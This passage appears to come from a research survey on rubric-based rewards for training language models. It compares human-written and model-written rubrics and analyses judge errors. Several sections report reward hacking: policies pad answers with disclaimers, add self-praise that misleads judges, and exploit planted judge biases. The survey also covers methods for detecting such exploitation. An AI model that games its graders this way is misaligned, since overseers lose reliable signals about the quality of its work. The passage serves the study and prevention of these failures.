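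In another case, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to identify the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from guessed figures. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

Here the human standard is more debatable. Someone who wanted a rough idea might well prefer a calculation based on a clearly stated assumption to being asked a question. Whether an assistant should ask or assume is partly a product decision, and the person who writes the rubric makes it according to their own views. That is an advantage if the writers know what users need, but it means some of the "unstated requirements" in such a benchmark are conventions, not facts about the task.

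### When judges misapply correct criteria

Even with human rubrics, no judge in the table exceeded 85.3%. Some of the shortfall comes from real ambiguity about which answer is better. The rest comes from judges that have the right criteria but don't follow them. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways this happens.

A judge may notice that an answer fails an essential requirement and still prefer it. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets at random. One answer supplied the whole function and the other only a patch. The judge noted that the patch failed the requirement but chose it for its better explanation.

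Judges also give criteria the wrong relative importance. A rubric for a comic screenplay required screenplay format and a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. One answer used the format but invented the player. The other named a real player, but put him in a college setting and wasn't a screenplay. The judge noted that both failed the NFL requirement, then counted the criteria each answer met and chose the one with four out of five. For the SQL request, a judge with the human rubric gave most weight to whether the code compiled, and picked a program skeleton whose conversion logic consisted of comments.

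Two answers about drinking water met every criterion, so the rubric could not separate them. The judge made up another consideration, healthy hydration practices, and used it to pick a winner.

Some of these errors would not occur in training, where a formula combines the verdicts and the judge can't overrule a failed criterion. But a weighted sum can still produce the error that the judge made in the screenplay case. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as hard constraints. A developer could, for instance, set the reward to zero whenever a response fails one of them.

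Better judges would reduce these errors, but human rubrics already provide most of their benefit with current judges. With Gemini-3-Flash, replacing the model's rubric with the human one removed about 65% of the wrong choices. A policy could still learn to exploit the remaining errors, but this benchmark doesn't test that because none of its answers came from a model trained against the rubrics.

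### Does the benchmark favour people?

In *RubricBench*, people supplied both the rubrics and the preferences used as the right answers, which could make human rubrics look good almost by definition. The design avoids the crudest form of this bias, in which annotators write a rubric to justify a choice, because the preferences come from earlier datasets and the annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers.

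Annotators with similar backgrounds and guidelines are likely to share views on matters such as when to refuse and when to ask a question. A rubric written by one group will then predict another group's preferences partly because of these shared conventions. This is not a problem if the aim is to train a model that such people like. But in medicine or research, people can agree and still be wrong, and high accuracy on *RubricBench* would not reveal the error.

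The size of the gap also depends on how the pairs were selected. Zhang and colleagues kept examples where superficial judgement fails and dropped the easy ones. On an ordinary mix of requests, judges would make fewer mistakes without a rubric, so a human rubric would have less to correct. The 22 to 28 points are best read as the advantage on requests where it is hard to see what matters.

The human rubrics also received more work. Each had two authors and a reviewer, and the team tested some of them against model answers that were not in the benchmark. The models mostly worked alone from the request. Letting a model revise its own list only partly makes up for this, because it has the same blind spots when revising as when writing. Some of the human rubrics' advantage may therefore come from the editing process rather than the people involved.

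Evidence from medicine supports the *RubricBench* result. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and compared them with rubrics written by physicians. Without help, the model's wording had little in common with the physicians', and another model rated the similarity in meaning as only moderate. However, results from a 14-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the best current models.

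Dhole also used the physicians' criteria to test how specific a rubric should be. Judges chose between a physician's answer and a deliberately poor one, using either no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by many conversations, or criteria for the particular conversation. The conversation-specific criteria worked best. The general ones often produced ties because both answers satisfied them. This test was easier than real grading, because a model had written the poor answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated conversations, and such answers are easy to detect with a specific rubric. Still, the result fits the SQL example, where the decisive criterion applies to almost no other request.

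### Where model-written criteria catch up

Models write better criteria when they can see examples written by experts. For each new conversation, Dhole retrieved similar ones and showed the model the rubrics physicians had written for them, with 20 examples per prompt. The resulting rubrics were closer to the physicians' own and better at separating good answers from bad ones. Further training on human rubrics also helped. These methods reduce the human work needed for each new prompt, but physicians still supply the judgement about what matters.

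A reference answer can help in a similar way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.) found that training worked better when the model writing the criteria could see a reference answer than when it saw only the prompt. An expert's answer to the SQL request would probably mention that full coverage is impossible, and a model could turn that into a criterion even if it would never have thought of it on its own.

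In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of models matching people without such help. They worked on long-form writing, such as reports, stories and advertisements. Their procedure lists many qualities that could matter for a request, merges those that overlap, removes those of little value, and then describes what each level of quality looks like. They used it to produce 19,000 pairs of prompts and rubrics, and trained a small model, RubricGen-4B, to write rubrics the same way.

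To compare sources of criteria, they kept the writing models fixed, gave them criteria as feedback on their drafts, and had a separate critic model score the revised texts. The table shows the results for three versions of DeepSeek-V3.

| Writer | Human-curated criteria | Criteria from Kimi-K2, a large open model | Criteria from RubricGen-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.803 | 0.809 | level with human |
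| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.824 | 0.855 | above human |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.864 |

For another writer, LongCat-Flash-Chat, the human-curated criteria did better. The differences in the table are small, at most 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, and a model assigned the scores, so they don't establish that the generated criteria are better. But they do show that people had no large advantage here, unlike in *RubricBench*.

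A writer revising a draft can act on a rubric's useful suggestions and loses little by following a superfluous one. But a judge comparing two answers has to turn the whole rubric into a choice, so superfluous criteria can change that choice and a missing one can make it wrong. Long-form writing may also depend less on a single hidden requirement than the requests in *RubricBench* do.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the procedure for writing criteria matters a great deal. They trained one 4-billion-parameter writer with rubrics from their step-by-step procedure, and another with rubrics that the same model had produced in a single call. After fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, the first scored 0.863 on the writing benchmark WritingBench and the second 0.766, up from 0.681 before training. So extra computation can improve a model's rubrics if it goes into a better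 procedure, even though Zhang and colleagues gained nothing from sampling and simple revision. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two writers also learned from different example texts and received different rubrics during testing.

Four human experts confirmed that the complete method improved the writing. Their average score for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.546 to 0.708. But Zhao and colleagues tested human-curated criteria only as feedback for revision, not as a training reward, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on human criteria would have written even better.

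Newer models might also have narrowed the gap since *RubricBench* appeared in March 2026. OpenAI says in its *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement that the model is better than its predecessors at handling ambiguous instructions, filling in routine gaps and asking when the answer could change the outcome. This is close to what the savings example requires. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's successor solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. Neither source measures rubric writing, and models that get better at hard problems with clear answers may not improve equally at seeing what a request leaves unsaid.

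### Judgement that is hard to itemise

People find some judgements difficult to express as criteria. An experienced researcher may think one proposed project is worth six months of work and another is not, without being able to list criteria that would match their own judgement of the next pair.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on this kind of choice. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

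Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept confident judgements whose two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated expert accuracy at 77%.

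That figure is an estimate. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and chance could explain the other models' scores. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking means little. More reasoning raised Fable 5's agreement with the researchers from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently.

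A written standard helped here as well. When Fable 5 was given the researchers' scoring instructions, its accuracy rose from 46% to 60%. Example judgements from the researchers helped some models and harmed others. The models' explanations suggest that they learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The instructions also failed in a way that resembled the errors on *RubricBench*. They told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. When two proposals responded to the same question, 42% of the models' explanations depended on that question, and hiding it raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, where the proposals responded to different questions. As in the SQL case, the models gave too much weight to the literal request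 and too little to whether the work was worth doing.

Models also tend to be too generous about research ideas. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares their verdicts on 327 proposals with labels derived from reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and with the judgements of experts who saw only the proposals. On average, models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals under either set of labels. A prompt that demanded harsher grading cut this to about 15%, but an overall score that accounts for both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6% under the expert labels. Much of the change therefore came from rejecting more proposals overall rather than from better identifying the sound ones.

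The comparison with researchers is also flawed. A commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record researchers' preferences, which nobody tested by carrying out the projects. *TasteVal* (2026) instead scores the choice of experiments by their results, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts on it. Some of the models' shortfall on *TASTE* may therefore come from not sharing researchers' preferences rather than from failing to recognise productive research.

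## Can a model in training game a carefully written rubric?

The answers in *RubricBench* came from models that had never trained against its rubrics. During training, a policy adapts to the rubric and the judge, and it can exploit two kinds of flaw to raise its score without doing better work. One is judge error, where the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, as with the missing doses in Note C. The other is omission, where every verdict is correct but the rubric has no criterion for something that matters. If the clinical-note rubric had no line about invented findings, Note D's reward would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the same as Note B's, and its advantage would rise from −1.34 to 0. Training would then no longer discourage invented findings.

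Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge error and omission separately and found both. A stronger judge greatly reduced judge error but did not fix omission. The study trained on model-written rubrics from a collection called RubricHub, so its results apply most directly to rubrics written by models. There is less evidence on human-written rubrics, but it suggests that they have the same weaknesses, perhaps to a lesser degree.

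### How judge errors become training gains

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's had to come from the judges' verdicts.

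Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and counted how many of them the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two panel models reject doesn't count as wrong, so the measure is conservative.

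| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 65% applies only to new credits, not to everything the judge credited. Part of the rise may reflect a shortage of real gains late in training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept climbing. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

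The panel could be wrong too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. On a measure that averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures, the panel models scored 79 to 81 out of 100, which is about how well human graders agree with each other. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Despite this small difference, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B over the training runs. The experts had graded ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models, so their verdicts are a weak guide to how accurately a judge will grade a policy that is learning to get high scores from it.

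Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 mistakes in which the judge wrongly gave credit. A smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The medical examples below are invented.

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%). The criterion asks for three warning signs with an explanation of each, and the judge passes an answer that only lists them.
- Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it (35%). The criterion asks why the patient should stop a medicine, and the judge passes an answer that tells the patient to stop but gives no reason.
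- Imprecise matching (29%). The criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the judge passes an answer that says only that pregnancy affects the blood.

The grading instructions already told judges to fail a criterion unless every part of it held, so stating the rule was not enough. The proportions barely changed during training or between judges, so the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake less often. An answer can benefit from all three exploits without looking like cheating if it touches on every expected topic but avoids exact claims.

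### A warning that needs no judge

Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a stopping signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and computed how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

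gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to produce these answers when it is shown the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as the rubric asks without being shown it.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop at that point.

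The method depends on the policy writing well when it can see the rubric, and here it did. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without the rubric in the prompt. But the gap can't reveal what the rubric omits, because answers written from the rubric will have the same omissions. The gap was also measured on single training runs, without repeats to show how much it varies by chance.

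### When the rubric leaves something out

To study omission, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what got worse during training.

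| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

However, the judges without a rubric were not neutral, because they were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Different instructions might have favoured the trained policy's coverage, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. Even so, a drop of almost three points in conciseness is hard to explain by the wording of the prompt.

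The proposed cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. A presence criterion rewards a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. An absence criterion penalises something undesirable, or requires the judge to check that the answer's claims are true. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. This imbalance is easy to create by accident, because a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in a good answer but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

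A policy can earn much more reward under such a rubric by adding material, with little risk of losing any. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to any answer and rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

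This evidence is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of incorrect claims was unrelated to presence criteria, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims. A judge that generally favors long answers could produce much the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would train one policy on the original rubrics and another on rubrics that give more weight to errors.

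An incomplete rubric isn't always so damaging. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving the rubrics incomplete lowered it only gradually. The harm probably depends on what is missing. A rubric that lacks a few facts still ranks responses roughly correctly, but one that lacks penalties for errors can reward padding on every prompt.

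### Do human-written rubrics hold up better?

The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench and found the same pattern in a weaker form. Judges without a rubric rated the trained policy 0.24 points lower overall than the original model, compared with 1.02 points lower on the RubricHub prompts. Among HealthBench prompts where both kinds of judging produced a clear winner, the trained policy won with the rubric but lost without it in 33% of cases, compared with 70% for RubricHub.

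We can't credit the physicians' penalties for this, because the policy never trained on the HealthBench rubrics. The HealthBench conversations also differ from the RubricHub prompts, and answers to them grew less during training, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The comparison shows that human authors also lean towards presence criteria, but not how a policy would behave after long training against their rubrics.

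A judge can still be too generous when humans wrote the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on model-written medical rubrics and regularly tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. Two judges graded the same answers against criteria written by physicians. The score from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, rose to 72%, while the score from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Nearly all the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini giving credit where Sonnet did not, and the reverse never exceeded 3.1% of criteria.

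He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, describe a more blatant exploit from a project at Meta. Experts wrote every prompt and rubric in the project's benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Writing all the training rubrics by hand would have taken too long, so the team fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert rubrics and had it write the rest. In early experiments, the policy, Llama 4 Maverick, learned to add remarks praising its own answers or declaring that they met every requirement, and these remarks misled the judge.

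He and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that an answer contain no odd artefacts, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and that it not break off mid-sentence. The policy received a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing either new criterion reduced the reward to 0. The *RubricBench* results had pointed to the need for this kind of hard constraint.

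According to He and colleagues, the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and the artefacts returned when they removed the criteria. The policy's score on their human-written benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, so the training did improve its work. But they give only examples of the exploit and do not report how often it occurred before or after the change. The exploit is also easy to fix, because anyone who reads a few answers will notice it and can describe it in a sentence. Writing a criterion against slightly imprecise medical claims is much harder.

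### Why errors that a policy can trigger do more harm

A judge's errors can be summed up in an index called J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

This is the quantity 1 − p − q from earlier, the average gap in reward between good and bad answers. If errors are random, the average reward for an answer is

average reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

The false-positive rate is the same for every answer in the group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. This leaves the true signal multiplied by J. If J is positive, the policy learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give bad answers.

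Random errors can therefore be very common without ruining a run. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. False positives do more damage than false negatives at the same J.

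An error that the policy can trigger is different, because J changes during training. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and 1% of bad answers contain it. J starts at 0.99, but the phrase earns a reward every time, so the policy uses it more often. Once every bad answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100%, J is zero and the policy has nothing left to learn from. The always-yes collapse described earlier also ends with J at zero, but in that case the policy changes the judge as well as the answers.

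Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer exactly. Random errors in the checker mainly delayed learning, even at a rate of 50%. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy started its answers with it and still mostly reasoned correctly, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy began to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

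The two words produced equally wrong verdicts but came with different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues also found a pair of error patterns in which the one with the lower initial error rate did more damage. Developers therefore can't tell from a judge's average accuracy whether it is safe to train against. They need to know which mistakes it makes, whether the policy can cause them, and what else changes in the answers when it does.

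*Rubric Dropout* describes a method meant to make such mistakes less rewarding without finding them first. At each step, the method ignores a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria, using the same selection for every rollout in the group. On average this only rescales the advantages, and full scores on the training rubrics stayed about the same. Dropping criteria also adds noise, which is greatest for rollouts whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Exploiting one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than giving an answer that is better in many ways, though the paper presents this explanation as an intuition and doesn't test it directly.

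Dropping some of the criteria helped, but only partly. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. On medical questions, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

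Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace an exploit to its cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding one known bias per run. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the normal rubric score whenever a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer. The features were certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The normal score is still available separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts earning the bonus while its answers get worse.

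Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of prompts: HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics, and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. They tested four biases on each set, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which exploitation began in those six, and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means good answers were more likely than poor ones to have the feature.

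| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy was quicker to exploit features that already appeared in good answers, probably because the normal reward was also reinforcing them. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the normal reward discouraged it for hundreds of steps. There were only six runs, but the policy exploited the features in the same order within both sets of prompts and when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus.

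Once the policy had found a feature, how fast it spread depended on how hard it was to produce. When asked directly, the untrained policy produced the words, tone or self-praise at least 95% of the time but the fixed format only 66% of the time, and the format spread most slowly. The two runs without exploitation (the tone on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench) might also have shown it with more training.

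The HealthBench runs also give some direct evidence on training with human-written rubrics. Without an added bias, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, it fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The physicians' criteria gave a useful signal, but they couldn't outweigh a consistent bonus from outside the rubric. Real judges' biases may be smaller or less consistent than this one.

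Wang and colleagues also tested whether they could detect exploitation from training logs without the separate scores. An AI agent that compared answers from early and late in training estimated when exploitation began to within about 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed all three HealthBench cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a single answer can look fine, so the exploit is visible only in a comparison of early and late answers.

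It would be better still to know before training which weakness a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The measure predicts that the policy will exploit the more common pattern first, even though the other is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

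Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with judges that compared each answer to a reference. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that best fooled the judge came first in only six of those 12 runs, and the policy's most common pattern in only two. They then recorded predictions before ten further runs and named the first exploit correctly in nine.

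Exploitation happened only on hard problems, as the GRPO formula would suggest. An exploit has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight rollouts to get a reward, but only 0.58 if six of the eight get one. A policy that can rarely earn a reward without exploiting the rubric therefore learns much more from each successful exploit.

The policy learned these exploits only after Lyu and colleagues planted them in the fine-tuning data. Of the original policy's 174,760 answers, 19 contained any of the 14 patterns, and without planting, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. Rubric judges are likely to be more exposed, because the answers that fool them are ones models often give without planting, such as a recommendation without its reason or an answer that meets only two of a criterion's three parts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, 39% of the new credits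 were already wrong at the first measurement.

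## Which method can cover very large numbers of samples?

Coverage can mean the number of prompts that have a standard, the number of rollouts a judge can score, or the number of kinds of failure the scoring detects. Self-assessment can cover as many prompts and rollouts as computing time allows, but it misses any failure that the policy can't recognise. A judge can use a human-written rubric to score any number of rollouts for the prompt it was written for, but not for a new prompt. Developers therefore have models write or adapt the criteria, which produces standards for far more prompts than people have written them for. Failures are the hardest to cover because a fixed standard detects fewer of them as the policy changes.

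### How many prompts have a rubric

The invented rubric for clinical notes doesn't mention any diagnosis or medicine, so a judge could use it for any consultation, but a note with the wrong dose could also pass. A criterion that states this patient's dose would catch the mistake but would be useless for the next patient. Specific criteria therefore catch more failures than general ones, but they cover fewer prompts and someone has to write them for each prompt.

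People have written rubrics for a few thousand prompts at a time. HealthBench is one of the larger collections, while ResearchRubrics, which Dhole also used, has only 101 research questions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes two more sets from the data company Scale AI, one of everyday requests and one of science and mathematics problems. RubricHub (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), built from existing collections of prompts, is much larger, but models wrote its rubrics.

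| Collection | Authors of the criteria | Prompts | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, everyday requests | People | 1,987 | 10 |
| Scale AI, science and mathematics | People | 2,196 | 18 |
| HealthBench | Physicians | 5,000 | 10 |
| RubricHub | Models | About 110,000 | Over 30 in writing and medicine |

The 300-step runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* drew 64 prompts per step, or 19,200 in all. That is enough for about ten passes through the 1,864 science and mathematics prompts that Scale AI set aside for training, but it would cover less than a fifth of RubricHub. Each extra pass gives the policy another chance to learn what a particular rubric leaves out.

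Models write RubricHub's criteria in three stages. First, several models each draft a rubric from the prompt, a sample answer and some general principles, because rubrics drafted from the prompt alone tend to be generic. Another model call then merges the drafts. Finally, a model compares two of the best answers available and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional, so that strong policies still have room to improve. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averaged only about 0.6 on these rubrics.

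This procedure improved on earlier model-written rubrics. When the team kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the rubrics with its own, a 14-billion-parameter policy's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. But Mahmoud and colleagues also used RubricHub to train the policy whose answers grew longer and less accurate, and neither the number of rubrics nor their length prevented this.

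Long rubrics also make it more expensive to grade many rollouts. At 30 criteria each, the 153,600 answers in a 300-step run would need about 4.6 million verdicts, which gives developers a reason to use a small judge. But in the RubricHub experiments, the policy scored 60.3 on HealthBench after training with a 7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 66.2 after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

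### Extending a standard to new prompts

The simplest way to cover new prompts is to write general principles and apply them to everything, as Bai and colleagues did with their 16 principles. Shan and Shao point out that this assumes the principles suit every input. Rezaei and colleagues added the same general requirements to every human-written rubric, and the policy's score on unseen prompts fell from 61.0 to 59.4 for everyday requests and rose from 39.2 to 39.7 for science and mathematics. General requirements may still stop a known exploit, as the two extra criteria did at Meta, but they added little here to rubrics that were already specific.

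Another approach starts from pairs of answers, because judging which of two answers is better is often easier than listing everything a good answer needs. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns such preferences into rubrics in four steps.

1. **Collect better and worse answers.** Some pairs come from existing preference datasets. For instruction-following tasks, a program identifies the answers that meet every requirement. For science and medicine, several models answer each question and two reward models rank the results.
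2. **Write the rubric.** GPT-4.1-mini sees the prompt and the answers in order of preference. It lists the prompt's explicit demands as "hard rules", notes what makes the better answers better, and rewrites each difference as a general principle. The instructions reject any criterion that mentions a particular name, number or fact.
3. **Filter for agreement.** A model uses the rubric to choose between the answers. Liu and colleagues keep the rubric for a pair only if this choice matches the recorded preference. Where a prompt has several answers, the rubric must also predict at least half of all the possible pairs correctly.
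4. **Train a rubric writer and a judge.** One 8-billion-parameter model learns to write the surviving rubrics from the prompt alone, and another learns to choose between answers with them.

After the fourth step, a new prompt no longer needs a pair of answers. The trained models averaged 70.1% accuracy across several preference benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without this training. Liu and colleagues also used the models' preferences to train a policy, but these helped less in medicine. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 when two other reward models were used.

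A useless rubric can pass the filter, because most judges would choose the better answer in many pairs without any rubric. The filter therefore removes rubrics that mislead the judge but keeps many that don't help. Comparing the judge's choices with and without the rubric would be a stricter test.

The ban on specific facts prevents the model from simply describing the better answer, but it also rules out criteria such as the correct dose or the missing interest rate in the savings question. This may be one reason the method recovered only about half of the human criteria on *RubricBench*.

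### Why a fixed standard covers less over time

Even a good rubric becomes less useful during training. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to saturation. Suppose a rubric awards 0.2 for including a dated follow-up plan in a clinical note. Once the policy includes one in every note, the criterion adds 0.2 to every reward in the group and gives GRPO no further training signal, even if the notes could still be much better.

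The policy also develops behaviour that the rubric's writer did not foresee. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer should mention limewater turning milky. An answer that does so gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant remark about acidic conditions or the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

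They also derive a limit on how much damage such gaps can do. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The difference between the update the policy receives and the one it should receive is then at most

G × (standard deviation of the missing part of the reward)

where G measures the typical size of the policy's gradient, which says how its answers respond to a small change in its weights. For one missing criterion with weight w that applies to a share p of the rollouts, the standard deviation is |w| × √(p(1 − p)).

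This helps explain why an omission can be harmless at first and serious later. Suppose the clinical-note rubric lacks its −4 criterion for invented findings. The standard deviation is about 0.4 if 1% of notes contain an invented finding and 2 if half of them do, so the limit on the error becomes five times as high although the rubric hasn't changed. The formula assumes correct verdicts. It gives only an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller.

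### Why judges miss more errors from stronger models

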